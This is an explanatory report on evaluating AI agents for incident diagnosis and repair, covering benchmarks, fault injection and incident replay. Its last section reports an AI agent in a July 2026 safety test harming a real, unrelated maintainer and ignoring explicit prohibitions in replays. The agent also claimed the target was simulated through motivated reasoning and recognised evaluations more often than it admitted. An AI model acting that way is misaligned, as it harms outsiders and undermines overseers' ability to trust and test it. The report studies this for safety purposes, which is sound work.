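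The table gives end-to-end success rates, first without noise and then with it.

| Agent and model | From older suites (34) | Similar (43) | New (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% / 45.1% | 58.9% / 44.2% | 17.9% / 10.3% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% / 52.0% | 70.5% / 56.6% | 28.2% / 48.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% / 51.0% | 61.2% / 50.4% | 15.4% / 17.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% / 27.5% | 32.6% / 30.2% | 10.3% / 12.8% |

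Developers have since released stronger models, so the differences between columns matter more than the scores themselves.

The agents were probably not reciting answers learned from AIOpsLab and ITBench, which are public and could have been in their training data. Three of the four agents did slightly better on the similar problems (middle column), which were new, than on the problems from those older suites. They may still have benefited from knowing these kinds of fault well.

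End-to-end success rates also don't show whether an agent got worse at diagnosis, repair or both. Without noise, Claude Code repaired 71.6% of the failures from the older suites and 74.4% of the new ones, but its diagnosis accuracy fell from 74.5% to 38.5%. Codex and Stratus with Sonnet got worse at both. Codex's repair rate fell from 66.7% to 41.0%, and Stratus's fell from 83.3% to 59.0%.

### How much 13 problems can show

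The 39 runs are three attempts at each of 13 problems, so they are not independent tests. If an agent always solves some problems and never solves the others, repeating them adds no information. In that worst case, Claude Code's score of 28.2% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, and its drop from the older problems is just over twice the drop's standard error. For Codex and for Stratus with Sonnet, the drop is more than three times its standard error. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the drops for those two, but is a somewhat more plausible explanation for Claude Code's.

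Claude Code's result with noise adds to the doubt. It solved 19 of the 39 runs on new failures with noise and only 11 (28.2%) without, although the noise gives no information about the cause. With noise, its score on new failures was only about three percentage points below its score on the older problems. If all 78 runs were independent and noise had no effect, a gap of at least eight solved runs would appear in about one comparison in 16. The table contains 12 such comparisons, so one gap of this size is not very surprising. Noise may also have made the agent investigate for longer, but either way the 28.2% is a shaky estimate.

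Running the same 13 problems more often would not help much. Testers might need about 100 different problems to measure the success rate on new failures to within ten percentage points.

The agents' drop in performance on SREGym's new failures could come from the failures being unfamiliar or from their being harder, and a larger sample would not show which. Many of the new failures combine several faults, start in hardware or the operating system, or produce no clear error. An experienced engineer would probably find them harder too, even after seeing each kind before.

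Clark and colleagues ranked all 90 problems by how often the agents solved them, and the rankings suggest that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. One ordinary mistake, a wrong setting for looking up other programs' addresses, appears in three applications. It was among the easiest problems in the hotel site, near the middle in the social network and among the hardest in an online shop. The fault was equally familiar each time, so the difference must come from its surroundings or the symptoms it produced. Another ordinary configuration mistake, which sends traffic to the wrong place, accounted for the three problems solved least often.

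"New" here also means only that the 13 problems were new to test suites. Researchers published a study of bad disk sectors in 2007 and one of metastable failures in 2021, and engineers have written about both many times since. Descriptions of both were almost certainly in the training data of the agents' models. Results on these problems are therefore little evidence of how agents would do on a type of failure that nobody has recorded.

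A fairer comparison would hold difficulty constant. Testers could ask engineers who had never seen the problems to solve them, then match each new failure with an older one that took the engineers equally long. If the agents still did worse on the new failures, unfamiliarity would be a better explanation than difficulty.

### The disk that nobody suspected

In one of the new problems, a disk sometimes returns errors when a program reads a file, and the databases on that machine crash with the message "input/output error". A human engineer who saw this on one machine would soon check the disk, usually by reading the operating system's log or running a standard disk-health tool.

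In nine runs without noise, three each by Stratus, Claude Code and Codex, no agent suggested either check. Their diagnoses scored at most 0.22, or two questions out of nine, and always scored zero on what had gone wrong. In some runs, the agent blamed dropped connections from a cache. In others, it blamed users for sending the cache too much traffic, or said the application should have handled the read error better. That criticism may be fair, but better error handling would not fix the failing disk.

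Clark and colleagues conclude that the agents don't understand how hardware affects the software above it. Another explanation that fits the runs is that the agents knew about failing disks but never considered one as a possible cause. They mainly used Kubernetes commands, which show applications and their settings much more readily than disks. An agent that starts with the application and finds something odd there has no obvious reason to check the hardware.

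The agents made the same mistake with ordinary faults. In the online shop, the front page had lost a setting it needed to reach another service. Stratus noticed that a different service had a low memory limit and raised it, leaving the real fault in place. Claude Code concentrated on the system that records requests, and neither agent inspected the front page.

In another case, a database had the wrong password. The agents could see that the network connection worked but the login failed, which points to the password. They often blamed a shortage of memory anyway. One agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password, but still concluded that the cause was a memory shortage.

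Accepting the first plausible anomaly is especially risky in a rare incident. Any large system contains unfixed oddities, such as tight memory limits. These are usually harmless, but an agent that knows no better explanation for the failure will readily settle on one as the cause. Noise makes this worse by adding new oddities. It lowered every agent's overall rate of correct diagnoses by two to eleven percentage points.

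### Repairs that worked after a wrong diagnosis

An agent can restore a service without correctly diagnosing the failure. Repairs succeeded in 68% to 89% of runs after a correct diagnosis and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one, depending on the agent and whether there was noise. Without noise, about 30% of the successful repairs by Stratus with Sonnet followed a wrong diagnosis, as did about 20% of those by Claude Code.

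Some of these repairs came from matching a symptom to its usual remedy. In others, the agent saw that its first repair hadn't worked and formed a new theory. SREGym grades only the diagnosis the agent submits before it starts repairing, so an agent that works out the cause later is still marked wrong. The figures therefore overstate how often agents fixed something they never understood.

Persistence seems to have helped Stratus recover from wrong diagnoses. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet averaged 1.9 repair attempts after a correct diagnosis. After a wrong one, it averaged 3.8 and read about four times as much information from the system. With noise, it averaged about 1.6 attempts in both cases, and its success after a wrong diagnosis fell from 62% to 44%. It often ran out of time in the noisy runs, which had a 30-minute limit.

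A correct diagnosis may contribute less to the repair than it appears from the figures, because some problems are easier both to diagnose and to repair. Comparing repair rates after correct and wrong diagnoses of the same problem would remove most of this effect.

These repairs complicate the meaning of p in the expected-harm sum. If mishandling an incident means failing to restore the service, a lucky repair counts as a success, even though each failed attempt before it can do damage on a live system.

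A wrong diagnosis can also affect the next incident, because agents such as Anthropic's Claude consult a log of past incidents. If an agent recorded that raising a memory limit had fixed a crash actually caused by a failing disk, the hardware problem would keep growing and the agent would be more likely to miss the next failing disk.

### Does an agent need to have seen it before?

Long-tail learning theory offers one explanation for poor results on rare incidents. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) considers data made up of many small subtypes, many of which appear only once in the training examples. In the simplest version of his model, other subtypes give no information about the right answer for a rare one, so a learner must memorise the single example or get similar cases wrong. It can't safely dismiss such examples as mistakes, because a genuine subtype that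 has appeared only once looks the same as a meaningless outlier.

The loss from failing to memorise is roughly

extra error = m × τ

where m is the number of subtypes seen once that the learner fails to memorise, and τ is the average probability that the next case belongs to any particular one of them.

In the earlier record of 400 incidents, 60 types appeared exactly once. Suppose another 30 appeared exactly twice. Those 30 types account for 2 × 30 = 60 of the 400 incidents, or 15%. By an extension of Good's method, the 60 types seen once will therefore make up about 15% of future incidents, so τ is about 0.25%. An agent that remembered none of these 60 types could mishandle up to an additional 15% of incidents compared with one that remembered them all.

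Memorising the record doesn't help with types that have never appeared, which make up another 15%. Feldman's argument explains why an agent needs to remember its rare cases, but it gives no reason to expect success on an unseen case unless that case resembles one the agent remembers.

Language models do show this pattern with facts. Kandpal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), found that models answered questions more accurately when more of their training documents mentioned the relevant facts. Models that could look up documents depended less on what they had seen in training. An incident log may help an agent in the same way if someone has recorded a similar incident.

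Diagnosis takes more than recalling facts, however. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Ruis and colleagues traced which training documents most influenced two models' answers. These documents often contained the answers to factual questions. They usually didn't contain the answers to simple mathematics problems, but many showed how to solve problems of that kind. This suggests that models can learn a method from some examples and apply it to others, although calculating the slope of a line is much simpler than diagnosing a failure in a data centre.

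The two accounts make different predictions about an incident.

| | Recorded once | Familiar faults in a new combination | Never recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent relies on remembered cases | Succeeds if it remembers or can look up the case | Finds the more familiar fault and stops | Applies the remedy for whatever looks most similar |
| The agent reasons from general principles | Succeeds if it can see the evidence | Finds both faults if both leave evidence | Can succeed if known principles explain the failure |

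The metastable results match the first prediction for combinations, since the agents found the visible fault and missed the other. But an agent could also produce this result if it reasoned well but stopped too early, or if it never saw the evidence, because the hidden limit caused no errors.

The disk problem could help separate these explanations. Testers could run it with no help, with an instruction to consider hardware as well as software, with a written account of an earlier disk failure, and with the operating system's disk errors shown to the agent at the start. If the instruction were enough, the agent would have had the knowledge but not used it. If only the account of the earlier failure worked, the agent would seem to depend on past cases. If the agent succeeded only when shown the disk errors, its main weakness would be in how it gathers evidence.

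A later experiment shows how much gathering evidence matters. Su, Pial and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis*, replaced the language-model agent with an ordinary program that collects evidence and a fast model, Jev, that only chooses from lists of options. This combination passed 80 of 105 diagnoses on 21 SREGym faults, in a median of under 15 seconds.

In one of these faults, a component of the social network kept running out of memory. Its configuration allowed 256 mebibytes, but a separate rule cut this to 16 whenever the component started. The program compared the two numbers and found a rule that applied to the component, and Jev identified this as the key evidence. Once the program had brought these facts together, the diagnosis didn't require memory of similar incidents or a long chain of reasoning.

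Someone had to write the comparison program, though, and it might not collect the evidence left by an unforeseen type of fault. Jev also can't name a cause that isn't among its options. The combination passed all five attempts at 16 of the faults and failed all five at the others, so the 105 diagnoses amount to only 21 tests.

None of these results shows how an agent would handle a type of incident absent from its training. Testers could come closer to measuring this by writing a new application with unusual rules, giving the agent the manual, and breaking something that the manual explains only indirectly. The agent could not remember a similar case in that application, though it might still recognise a general pattern from another one.

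### Scores on newer suites

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests a wider range of models than SREGym's paper, but only on diagnosis. In each of its 59 tasks, the model gets a snapshot of a failed Kubernetes system and must list the components that caused the failure. When the suite came out in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. Newer models have since scored higher, so these results are a baseline for comparison.

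A model scores zero on a case if it misses any root cause. If it finds them all, its score is the share of components on its list that were causes. Claude scored 47%, but it may have found the cause in more than 47% of cases, because listing extra components also lowers the score. A model that always found the one true cause but added one component that wasn't a cause would score 50%. Its list would still be useful to an engineer, who would have only two things to check, but an agent acting alone might repair the wrong one first.

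Longer investigations did not bring better scores. GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 steps per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 and scored only 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that investigated too much tended to add symptoms and other false causes to their lists of causes. In SREGym, agents often settled on the first anomaly they found. Telling an agent to investigate for longer would correct that mistake but could lead it to list more false causes. An agent needs to look for evidence that would rule out its current theory, and neither the number of steps nor the final score measures whether it does.

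Clark and colleagues say that the monitoring company Datadog and the makers of Devin Oncall both reported SREGym results when they released their commercial agents. Datadog's agent, described in *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* (Sugue, 2026), is a model trained to investigate alerts before an engineer starts work. It is cheap enough to run often and early in an incident. Clark and colleagues warn that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for trusting an agent with a live system. SREGym's largest application has about 40 services, whereas companies such as Netflix and Uber run thousands.

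Commercial use will also make the new failures familiar to agents. SREGym's code is public, its creators want to make it a training environment for agents, and developers have a reason to practise on any test that customers look at. If a later model solves the disk problem, it may have learned to check hardware, or only that this problem has a bad disk. ITBench-AA guards against this by keeping 19 of its 59 tasks private. SREGym's testers could similarly keep some combinations of faults secret and replace them after each round of tests.

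## Do injected faults resemble real ones?

Keeping test problems secret stops developers from practising on them, but it doesn't make the problems realistic. A tester who injects a fault chooses what breaks, where and how badly. If these choices make the incident easier or harder than a real one, or different in some other way, the measured probability of mishandling, p, won't apply to real incidents.

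### A rule that counts alerts

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked how hard the public tests of root cause analysis are. They wrote a deliberately crude program, SimpleRCA, which raises an alert when a measurement leaves its usual range, when a service takes about three times as long as normal to respond, or when the logs contain unusually many words such as "error". It then names the service with the most alerts as the root cause.

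They compared its accuracy with results reported for leading methods on 11 datasets from four widely used test suites. These are six of the 11:

| Dataset | Leading method | Its accuracy | SimpleRCA's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCAEval RE2, train-ticket service | BARO | 67% | 80% |
| RCAEval RE3, Sock Shop | BARO | 0% | 83% |
| Nezha, train-ticket service | Nezha | 87% | 93% |
| Nezha, online shop | Nezha | 93% | 91% |
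| AIOps-2021 | ART | 72% | 63% |
| Eadro, train-ticket service | Eadro | 99% | 81% |

SimpleRCA did better on seven of the 11 datasets. It lost by more than ten percentage points only on the two Eadro datasets, where Fang and colleagues say the test cases closely resembled the training cases.

Six of the seven wins were against BARO, which was at a disadvantage because it uses only measurements, while SimpleRCA also uses logs. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) report in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* that on two of the RE2 applications, BARO also named the database's disk activity as the cause in 158 of 180 cases, whatever the injected fault was. CIRCA, another published method, beat SimpleRCA on both applications. But Hu and colleagues also tested a different threshold rule, which picks the service whose measurements changed most, and it beat CIRCA on all three RE2 applications,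 so the tests do seem easy enough for simple rules.

### Where the symptoms appear

To find out why, Fang and colleagues sorted the 737 cases in these datasets by which services showed clear symptoms, such as an error count more than twice its normal level.

| Where clear symptoms appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the service with the injected fault | 68% |
| In no service | 18% |
| More strongly in another service than in the one with the fault | 14% |

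They add the first two rows and conclude that 86% of the cases are too simple or too weak to be useful. In the simple cases, only one service looks abnormal, so an agent can find the fault without understanding how the services depend on each other. In the weak cases, no service looks abnormal, and there may be too little evidence for any agent to find the fault, so a wrong answer is a poor measure of the agent's skill. The remaining 14% require some tracing from one service to another. For example, a slow database might make a website's front page time out, so that the front page logs most of the errors.

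The table shows that most cases make poor tests, but it can't show that they are unrealistic, because Fang and colleagues didn't count how often each pattern occurs in real incidents. If most real faults also stay within one service, a test full of such faults would be both easy and realistic.

### Why 9,152 injections gave 1,430 failures

Fang and colleagues then built a harder set. They injected 31 types of fault into TrainTicket, a train-booking application with 50 services, while simulated customers used it in constantly changing ways. Each run had four minutes of normal operation and four minutes with the fault. A case counted as valid only if customers' requests failed significantly more often or became much slower. Only 1,430 of the 9,152 injections, or 15.6%, met this standard.

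Some faults had no visible effect because they were the wrong strength. To overload a processor, the injection tool starts a program that competes with the application for computing time. If the program uses too little, the application runs normally, and if it uses too much, the operating system may stop the program. Nearly all the first attempts to overload processors or memory failed in one of these ways. Others did nothing visible because they were in code that the simulated customers never used. But cancelling requests between services harmed customers every time.

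Discarding harmless injections makes sense for testing how an agent handles incidents, but the four-minute limit also excludes faults that do their damage slowly, such as a memory leak that brings a service down overnight. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their filter misses subtle failures. How often they tried each type of fault also depended on how many places the tool could inject it, not on how often it occurs in real systems. The average score on the 1,430 cases therefore does not estimate the average score on real incidents.

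The 11 published methods tested on this set ranked the right service first in 21% of cases on average. The best, MicroRCA, did so in 37% of cases, and SimpleRCA in 28%, better than seven of the 11. SimpleRCA also ranked the right service in its top five in 80% of cases, more often than any published method. The new cases are clearly harder, but most of the sophisticated methods still do no better on them than counting alerts.

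Some methods failed because they detect faults only by increases in activity. When a fault kills a service outright, its measurements stop arriving, and these methods treat the missing data as normal. Almost every method scored close to zero when the fault was a wrong clock or a random DNS answer.

None of the 11 methods is a language-model agent, so these scores don't predict how well current agents would do. All the cases come from one application, and Fang and colleagues did not compare them with real incidents. The set may be more realistic than the older ones, but its difficulty alone is not evidence of that.

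### Type, location, trigger and propagation

Researchers were asking how closely injected faults resemble real ones long before language models could operate systems. Their work suggests checking a fault's type, its location, the conditions that trigger it and how its effects spread.

An injection tool may be unable to produce some types of real fault. *On the Emulation of Software Faults by Software Fault Injection* (Madeira, Costa and Vieira, 2000) compared real software bugs with the faults that a tool called Xception could inject. Xception could not reproduce about 44% of the bugs, no matter how many faults it injected.

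Location and trigger matter because a bug in a live system has usually gone undetected in the developers' tests. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* describes more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems. Regression tests, which developers rerun after each change, consistently caught up to 72% of the injected bugs, so those bugs would rarely reach customers. The share of realistic bugs also depended on where in the program they were injected.

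In *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software*, Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2010) injected more than 40,000 bugs into a database system and ran its real test suite two million times. They judged that 15% of the bugs would not realistically have escaped testing, and reduced this share by selecting bugs according to what triggers them.

Fang and colleagues' filter may make injected code bugs less realistic. It keeps bugs that harm customers within four minutes of ordinary use, which developers' tests are good at catching. A bug that appears only on 29 February can pass every test and then cause an incident years later. To get closer to real bugs, testers could run the application's own tests on each injected bug, discard those the tests catch, and search for unusual requests that trigger the rest. Failing disks and overloaded networks don't need this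 check, because software testing can't keep them out of a live system.

The effects of a fault also have to spread realistically, and a small application may not allow this. The longest chain of services calling one another had two to five steps in the older datasets and seven in Fang and colleagues' set. Large companies run thousands of services, so a real fault can affect a service whose engineers have never heard of the one that broke.

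Small differences between a test and a real incident can matter even if they are unrelated to the fault, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently.

### The same models on injected and real faults

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027; public by November 2026) directly compares injected faults with real ones. It tests agents on data pipelines, in which tables are calculated from earlier tables. In one example, out-of-date exchange rates make a company's daily revenue appear as $124 million instead of $127 million. Nothing crashes and no error appears, and the agent has to trace the wrong figure back to the exchange-rate table.

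Kwok and colleagues tested three models on both injected faults and faults taken from real users' problems. The table shows how often each model named the right cause.

| Model | Injected faults (128 runs) | Real faults (39 or 40 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 0.0% |

The models ranked in the same order on both sets. With only three models, this would happen by chance one time in six. An earlier comparison, with three older OpenAI models and ten real incidents, also gave matching rankings, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

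In that earlier comparison, the injected and real faults shared no fault family. The injected ones mostly damaged a pipeline's structure, for example by renaming a column. The real ones were almost all queries that ran without errors but answered the wrong question. The models ranked in the same order on both sets even though the sets tested different things, perhaps because a generally stronger model does better at both.

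The success rates on injected faults did not carry over to real ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 31% of the injected faults but only 2.6% of the real ones, so an operator who used the first figure as p would overestimate the expected harm by a factor of 12. The operator would underestimate the harm for DeepSeek's model. Injected faults would also understate the gap between the models, because DeepSeek's model failed about twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol on injected faults and 37 times as often on real ones. That difference could easily change whether the better model is worth its price.

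These differences are much too large to be chance, but something other than the faults being real may explain them. Kwok and colleagues took faulty queries that users had reported and put them in their own pipelines, which they filled with generated data. In the ten-incident comparison, the correct answer was always the report containing the user's query, whereas in the injected cases the cause was always upstream of the symptom. A model that habitually names something upstream could therefore do well on the injected faults and fail on all the real ones. It could also get a perfect score on the real ones without diagnosing anything if it always named the report instead.

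This explanation fits some of the older models' mistakes. In the ten real incidents, 15 of their answers named the wrong object. Six of those objects were too far upstream, and the other nine were off the path. If the 40 later incidents had the same structure, that could explain much of the gap between 97% and zero. A fairer test would place injected and real faults at the same positions in the same pipelines.

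The models also investigated real cases differently from injected ones. In some injected cases, a written incident report was available but optional, and the older models opened it in at most 3.5% of runs. In the real cases, only the report recorded what the user had wanted, and they opened it every time. A tester who had seen only the injected cases might have concluded that these agents ignore incident reports.

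### Choosing a method on one system for use on another

Papers differ in what they call "real". Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, warn that results on synthetic data may not carry over to real systems. Their synthetic data are numbers generated by a program, and their real systems are demonstration applications with injected faults, like those that Fang and colleagues criticise as too simple. One method, RCD, scored 0.89 out of 1 on small examples from its authors' data generator. On a version of the train-ticket application, it scored between 0.01 and 0.31 depending on the fault, while random guessing scored about 0.07.

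Results can also fail to carry over from one test system to another. Hu and colleagues compared diagnosis methods on 11 systems from three public test suites. They held out each system in turn, chose the method with the best average on the others in its suite, and checked how it did on the held-out system. When they chose among published methods only, another of those methods did better on three of the 11 systems, by up to 12.5 percentage points. When they also included simple rules and baselines, another method did better than the chosen one on nine systems, by up to 37.5 points.

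The largest losses occurred on systems with only eight cases, where each case counts for 12.5 points. The worst loss among published methods is therefore equal to one case.

An earlier version of the paper, from June 2026, reported a maximum loss of 24.8 points on a demonstration shop called Sock Shop, but that figure is not in the current version. Hu and colleagues explain that their first runs on this suite had read the raw data files instead of the reduced tables supplied with them. They noticed only because one of BARO's scores didn't match the published figure. BARO's accuracy on Sock Shop is 20% with the raw files and 85% with the reduced tables, so using the wrong files lowered accuracy far more than choosing the wrong method did in the corrected results.

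In the corrected results, the size of one published method's lead over another was a good guide to whether it held across the systems already tested, but it didn't help predict the result on a new one. Of the 15 leads that were larger on average than their variation from system to system, 14 held on every system, while six of the eight smaller leads reversed on at least one. But an operator has to choose a method before seeing results from the new system. When Hu and colleagues calculated the same quantities without the held-out system, four of the 19 choices with a large lead were wrong, compared with four of the 17 with a small one.

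The stable order of models in DataTrace is therefore encouraging, but operators can't rely on it. An operator choosing between two agents should test both on a copy of their own system, with the monitoring data the agents will receive.

### When practice teaches the wrong response

Unrealistic incidents can do more harm in training than in testing, because the trainee may learn from them. In November 2001, American Airlines flight 587 crashed in New York shortly after take-off, killing 265 people. When the aircraft hit turbulence from another airliner's wake, the first officer pushed the rudder pedals hard from side to side, and the force broke off the tail fin.

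The US National Transportation Safety Board, investigating the crash, examined a simulator exercise that the airline used to teach pilots to recover from such turbulence. The simulator briefly disabled the controls so that the aircraft would roll to a steep angle before the pilot could correct it. The board concluded that the exercise could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of what wake turbulence does to a large aircraft, and could have taught control movements that would have a very different effect in flight. It named parts of the training programme and the design of the rudder controls as contributing to the crash, but could not establish how much this exercise had influenced the first officer.

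The simulator's designers sensibly disabled the controls, because pilots can't practise recovering from a steep roll if they prevent it. Fault injection involves a similar compromise. A tester may make a fault unusually severe, or switch off an automatic repair, so that the agent has something to fix. An agent trained on hundreds of such incidents could learn to respond to every alert with a forceful repair. Adding false alarms, and incidents that end by themselves if the agent waits, would make this less likely.

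Developers already train agents on injected faults. In one experiment by Kwok and colleagues, training raised a model's accuracy from 29.2% to 36.7% on injected faults it had not seen. The improvement might carry over to real incidents, or the model might partly have learned patterns specific to the program that injects the faults. Kwok and colleagues describe how to test a related kind of training on real incidents, but they have not run that experiment.

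### Replaying real incidents

Testers can avoid some of these problems by replaying past incidents. The monitoring company Datadog does this for Bits, its agent for investigating incidents. In *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team*, Shan and Ratchford call tests on real incidents the most reliable way to measure progress. Datadog has a commercial interest in this view because it sells the agent and holds an enormous archive of monitoring data. But Shan and Ratchford give a good example of what a synthetic test might leave out. In one real incident, messages between programs were arriving late. An early version of Bits made 12 queries, and one of them found the cause. Others returned alarming but unrelated errors from another service, and the agent gave the wrong answer.

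Barton's *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* explains how Datadog builds a replay. Each test pairs the known root cause, which the agent can't see, with a reconstruction of the monitoring data available at the time. The first reconstructions contained only data closely related to the cause, and the agent did better on them than in real investigations. Datadog then added data from other components, including some that only belonged to the same team or had a similar name. SREGym adds random disturbances to its tests for a similar reason.

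With the broader data, the agent's pass rate fell by roughly 11%. Datadog also lost 35% of its tests because some of the original monitoring data had expired. The set of tests changed along with the amount of noise, so the noise may not account for the whole fall. Barton says the new results predict how the agent performs for customers, but gives no figures.

Unlike an injected fault, a real incident also doesn't come with an answer known for certain. Datadog starts from customers' comments on the agent's investigations and has Bits work out a full explanation, which people check if its confidence score is low. The agent therefore helps to write the answers used to grade it. If it misunderstands an incident in the same way when writing the answer and when being tested, its mistake will be marked as correct. Datadog compared the explanations with human judgements, but Barton doesn't report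 how often they agreed.

Like Cloud-OpsBench's snapshots, a replay of monitoring data can't show an agent the effect of a repair. An agent that investigates in an unexpected way may also ask for data that nobody saved. Injecting the same fault into a running copy of the system solves both problems, but brings back the question of how closely the copy resembles the original.

Above all, records contain only what has already happened. In the earlier example of 400 recorded incidents, about 15% of future incidents would be of types not in the record, so even a perfect replay of all 400 would leave those types untested. A rare type may be missing even if everyone knows it is possible. For example, ten years of the invented company's records would probably not include a lost database with corrupt backups.

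Testers can combine the two approaches. They could inject the database loss into a copy of the system while replaying unrelated errors and alerts recorded during real incidents. The agent would then have to find a fault the company has never experienced among distractions that occur every week. Testers would still have to think of the fault themselves, because replay supplies only the distractions.

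## Replaying an unexpected incident: the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test

Testers sometimes discover a type of incident only when an agent causes one. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was testing an agent that ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. During the test, the agent acted harmfully towards a real software project and its maintainer, who had no connection to it. The agent's task was a hacking exercise rather than an operations job, but like many operational agents, it was working on a hard problem for a long time without supervision.

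The institute had deliberately made the conditions permissive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the agent had internet access and that the company's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, ten of the 122 runs of the exercise across several models included unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute has found no real-world harm from these actions.

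According to Cyber Daily, the institute admitted that it had not anticipated how far the agents would go. A setup mistake had also left the tasks with no apparent solution, and the institute had not thought that models trained to behave well needed to be told to leave outsiders alone. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute was still unsure in August how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. The original record could not settle this because it covered only what the agent did once, in one set of circumstances.

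### Restoring the moment before

The institute therefore recreated the situation and ran it many times. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces this work, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the software periodically has it summarise its work and continue from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary from just before a key harmful step, edited it, and let the model continue from it for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access generated the replies to the agent's commands, matching the original records where possible. Another model then classified each run. A run counted as harmful if the agent took, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

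The researchers wrote 16 edits, most of them facts the agent could have discovered earlier. Some indicated that the agent was on the live internet, that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, or that the plan would affect real people. They ran each model 25 times with each even number of edits from 0 to 16, for a total of 225 runs per model. In another variant, they added a section instructing the agent to leave the maintainer alone and undo what it had already done.

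| Summary given to Mythos 5 | Harmful runs | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 edits | 25 of 25 | 86% to 100% |
| All 16 edits and an explicit prohibition | 3 of 25 | 3% to 31% |

Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate. With 25 runs, the test would have detected a large drop but could have missed one of a few percentage points. The prohibition lowered the rate greatly, but an agent that ignores a direct prohibition 12% of the time is still not safe to leave unsupervised.

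Only the comparison in the table isolates a single addition. The researchers picked the smaller sets of edits at random, so the results show that adding more facts didn't help, but not what effect each fact had. The added section also contained several things, including a direct order and information about scope. One of the 16 edits had already placed the maintainer outside the authorised targets, so the order may have mattered more than the information about scope. Testers could check this by adding the two separately.

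The edited summary was also odd because it described the target as real and out of bounds, yet still listed further steps against the maintainer. An agent that had discovered these facts itself might have written a different plan. Järviniemi and colleagues add that limits on a task would normally come from the user or the standing instructions, which a model may take more seriously than its own notes.

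Replays can also show that an agent's good behaviour was lucky. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of other incidents in which its models had reached real systems during tests. In one, an internal model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real. When the researchers restarted the model from points in the record of that incident, it usually kept going.

### Asking the agent and watching it

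Järviniemi and colleagues also stopped at the restored moment and asked the models direct questions. Once the summary had about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. Its behavior when it resumed the task did not change, even with 16 edits.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in circumstances where, when asked, they had said that continuing would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and conduct depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

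The longer Mythos 5 worked, the more often it said that the maintainer was part of the simulation. A separate model reviewed what the agent had learned in 25 of these runs. It found evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and evidence of a link in one.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for its conclusion. In 12% of its answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its environment was artificial, though the year really was 2026. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers identified, in any model, supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured whatever conclusion let the model finish its task. They have only indirect evidence for this because they could not examine the training.

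An operator could make the same mistake with a questionnaire. An agent may correctly answer that nobody should overwrite the last good backup, then overwrite it three hours into an outage because it has convinced itself that another copy exists. The operator would need a staged outage to find out whether the agent follows the rule under pressure.

### Lower rates and more suspicion

To find out whether the July incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with an opportunity to harm an outsider. The table shows how often each model attempted the most serious step. The intervals are calculated from the rounded rates, on the assumption that every run is independent.

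| Model | Runs | Attempted the most serious step | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 200 | 8% | 5% to 13% |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 60% | 56% to 64% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 1% | 0.3% to 2% |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0.3% | 0.01% to 2% |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0% | 0% to 1% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 500 | 0% | 0% to 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 500 | 7% | 5% to 10% |
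| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 300 | 32% | 27% to 38% |

The runs repeated the same 100 scenarios two to five times, so the true intervals are wider. If the repeats added no information, the interval for Mythos 5 would be about 50% to 70%, and the upper bound for Opus 5.5 would be about 3%. Even then, the drop after Mythos 5 is far too large to be due to chance.

Only Anthropic's models improved, since OpenAI's rates rose from one model to the next. A low rate can also reflect a lack of ability. When GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 held back, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while the newer Anthropic models mostly reasoned that the step was harmful or out of scope.

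But those newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards about the exercise's purpose, it identified a test of conduct 45% of the time. A model can therefore be able to recognise a test far more often than it mentions one in its written reasoning.

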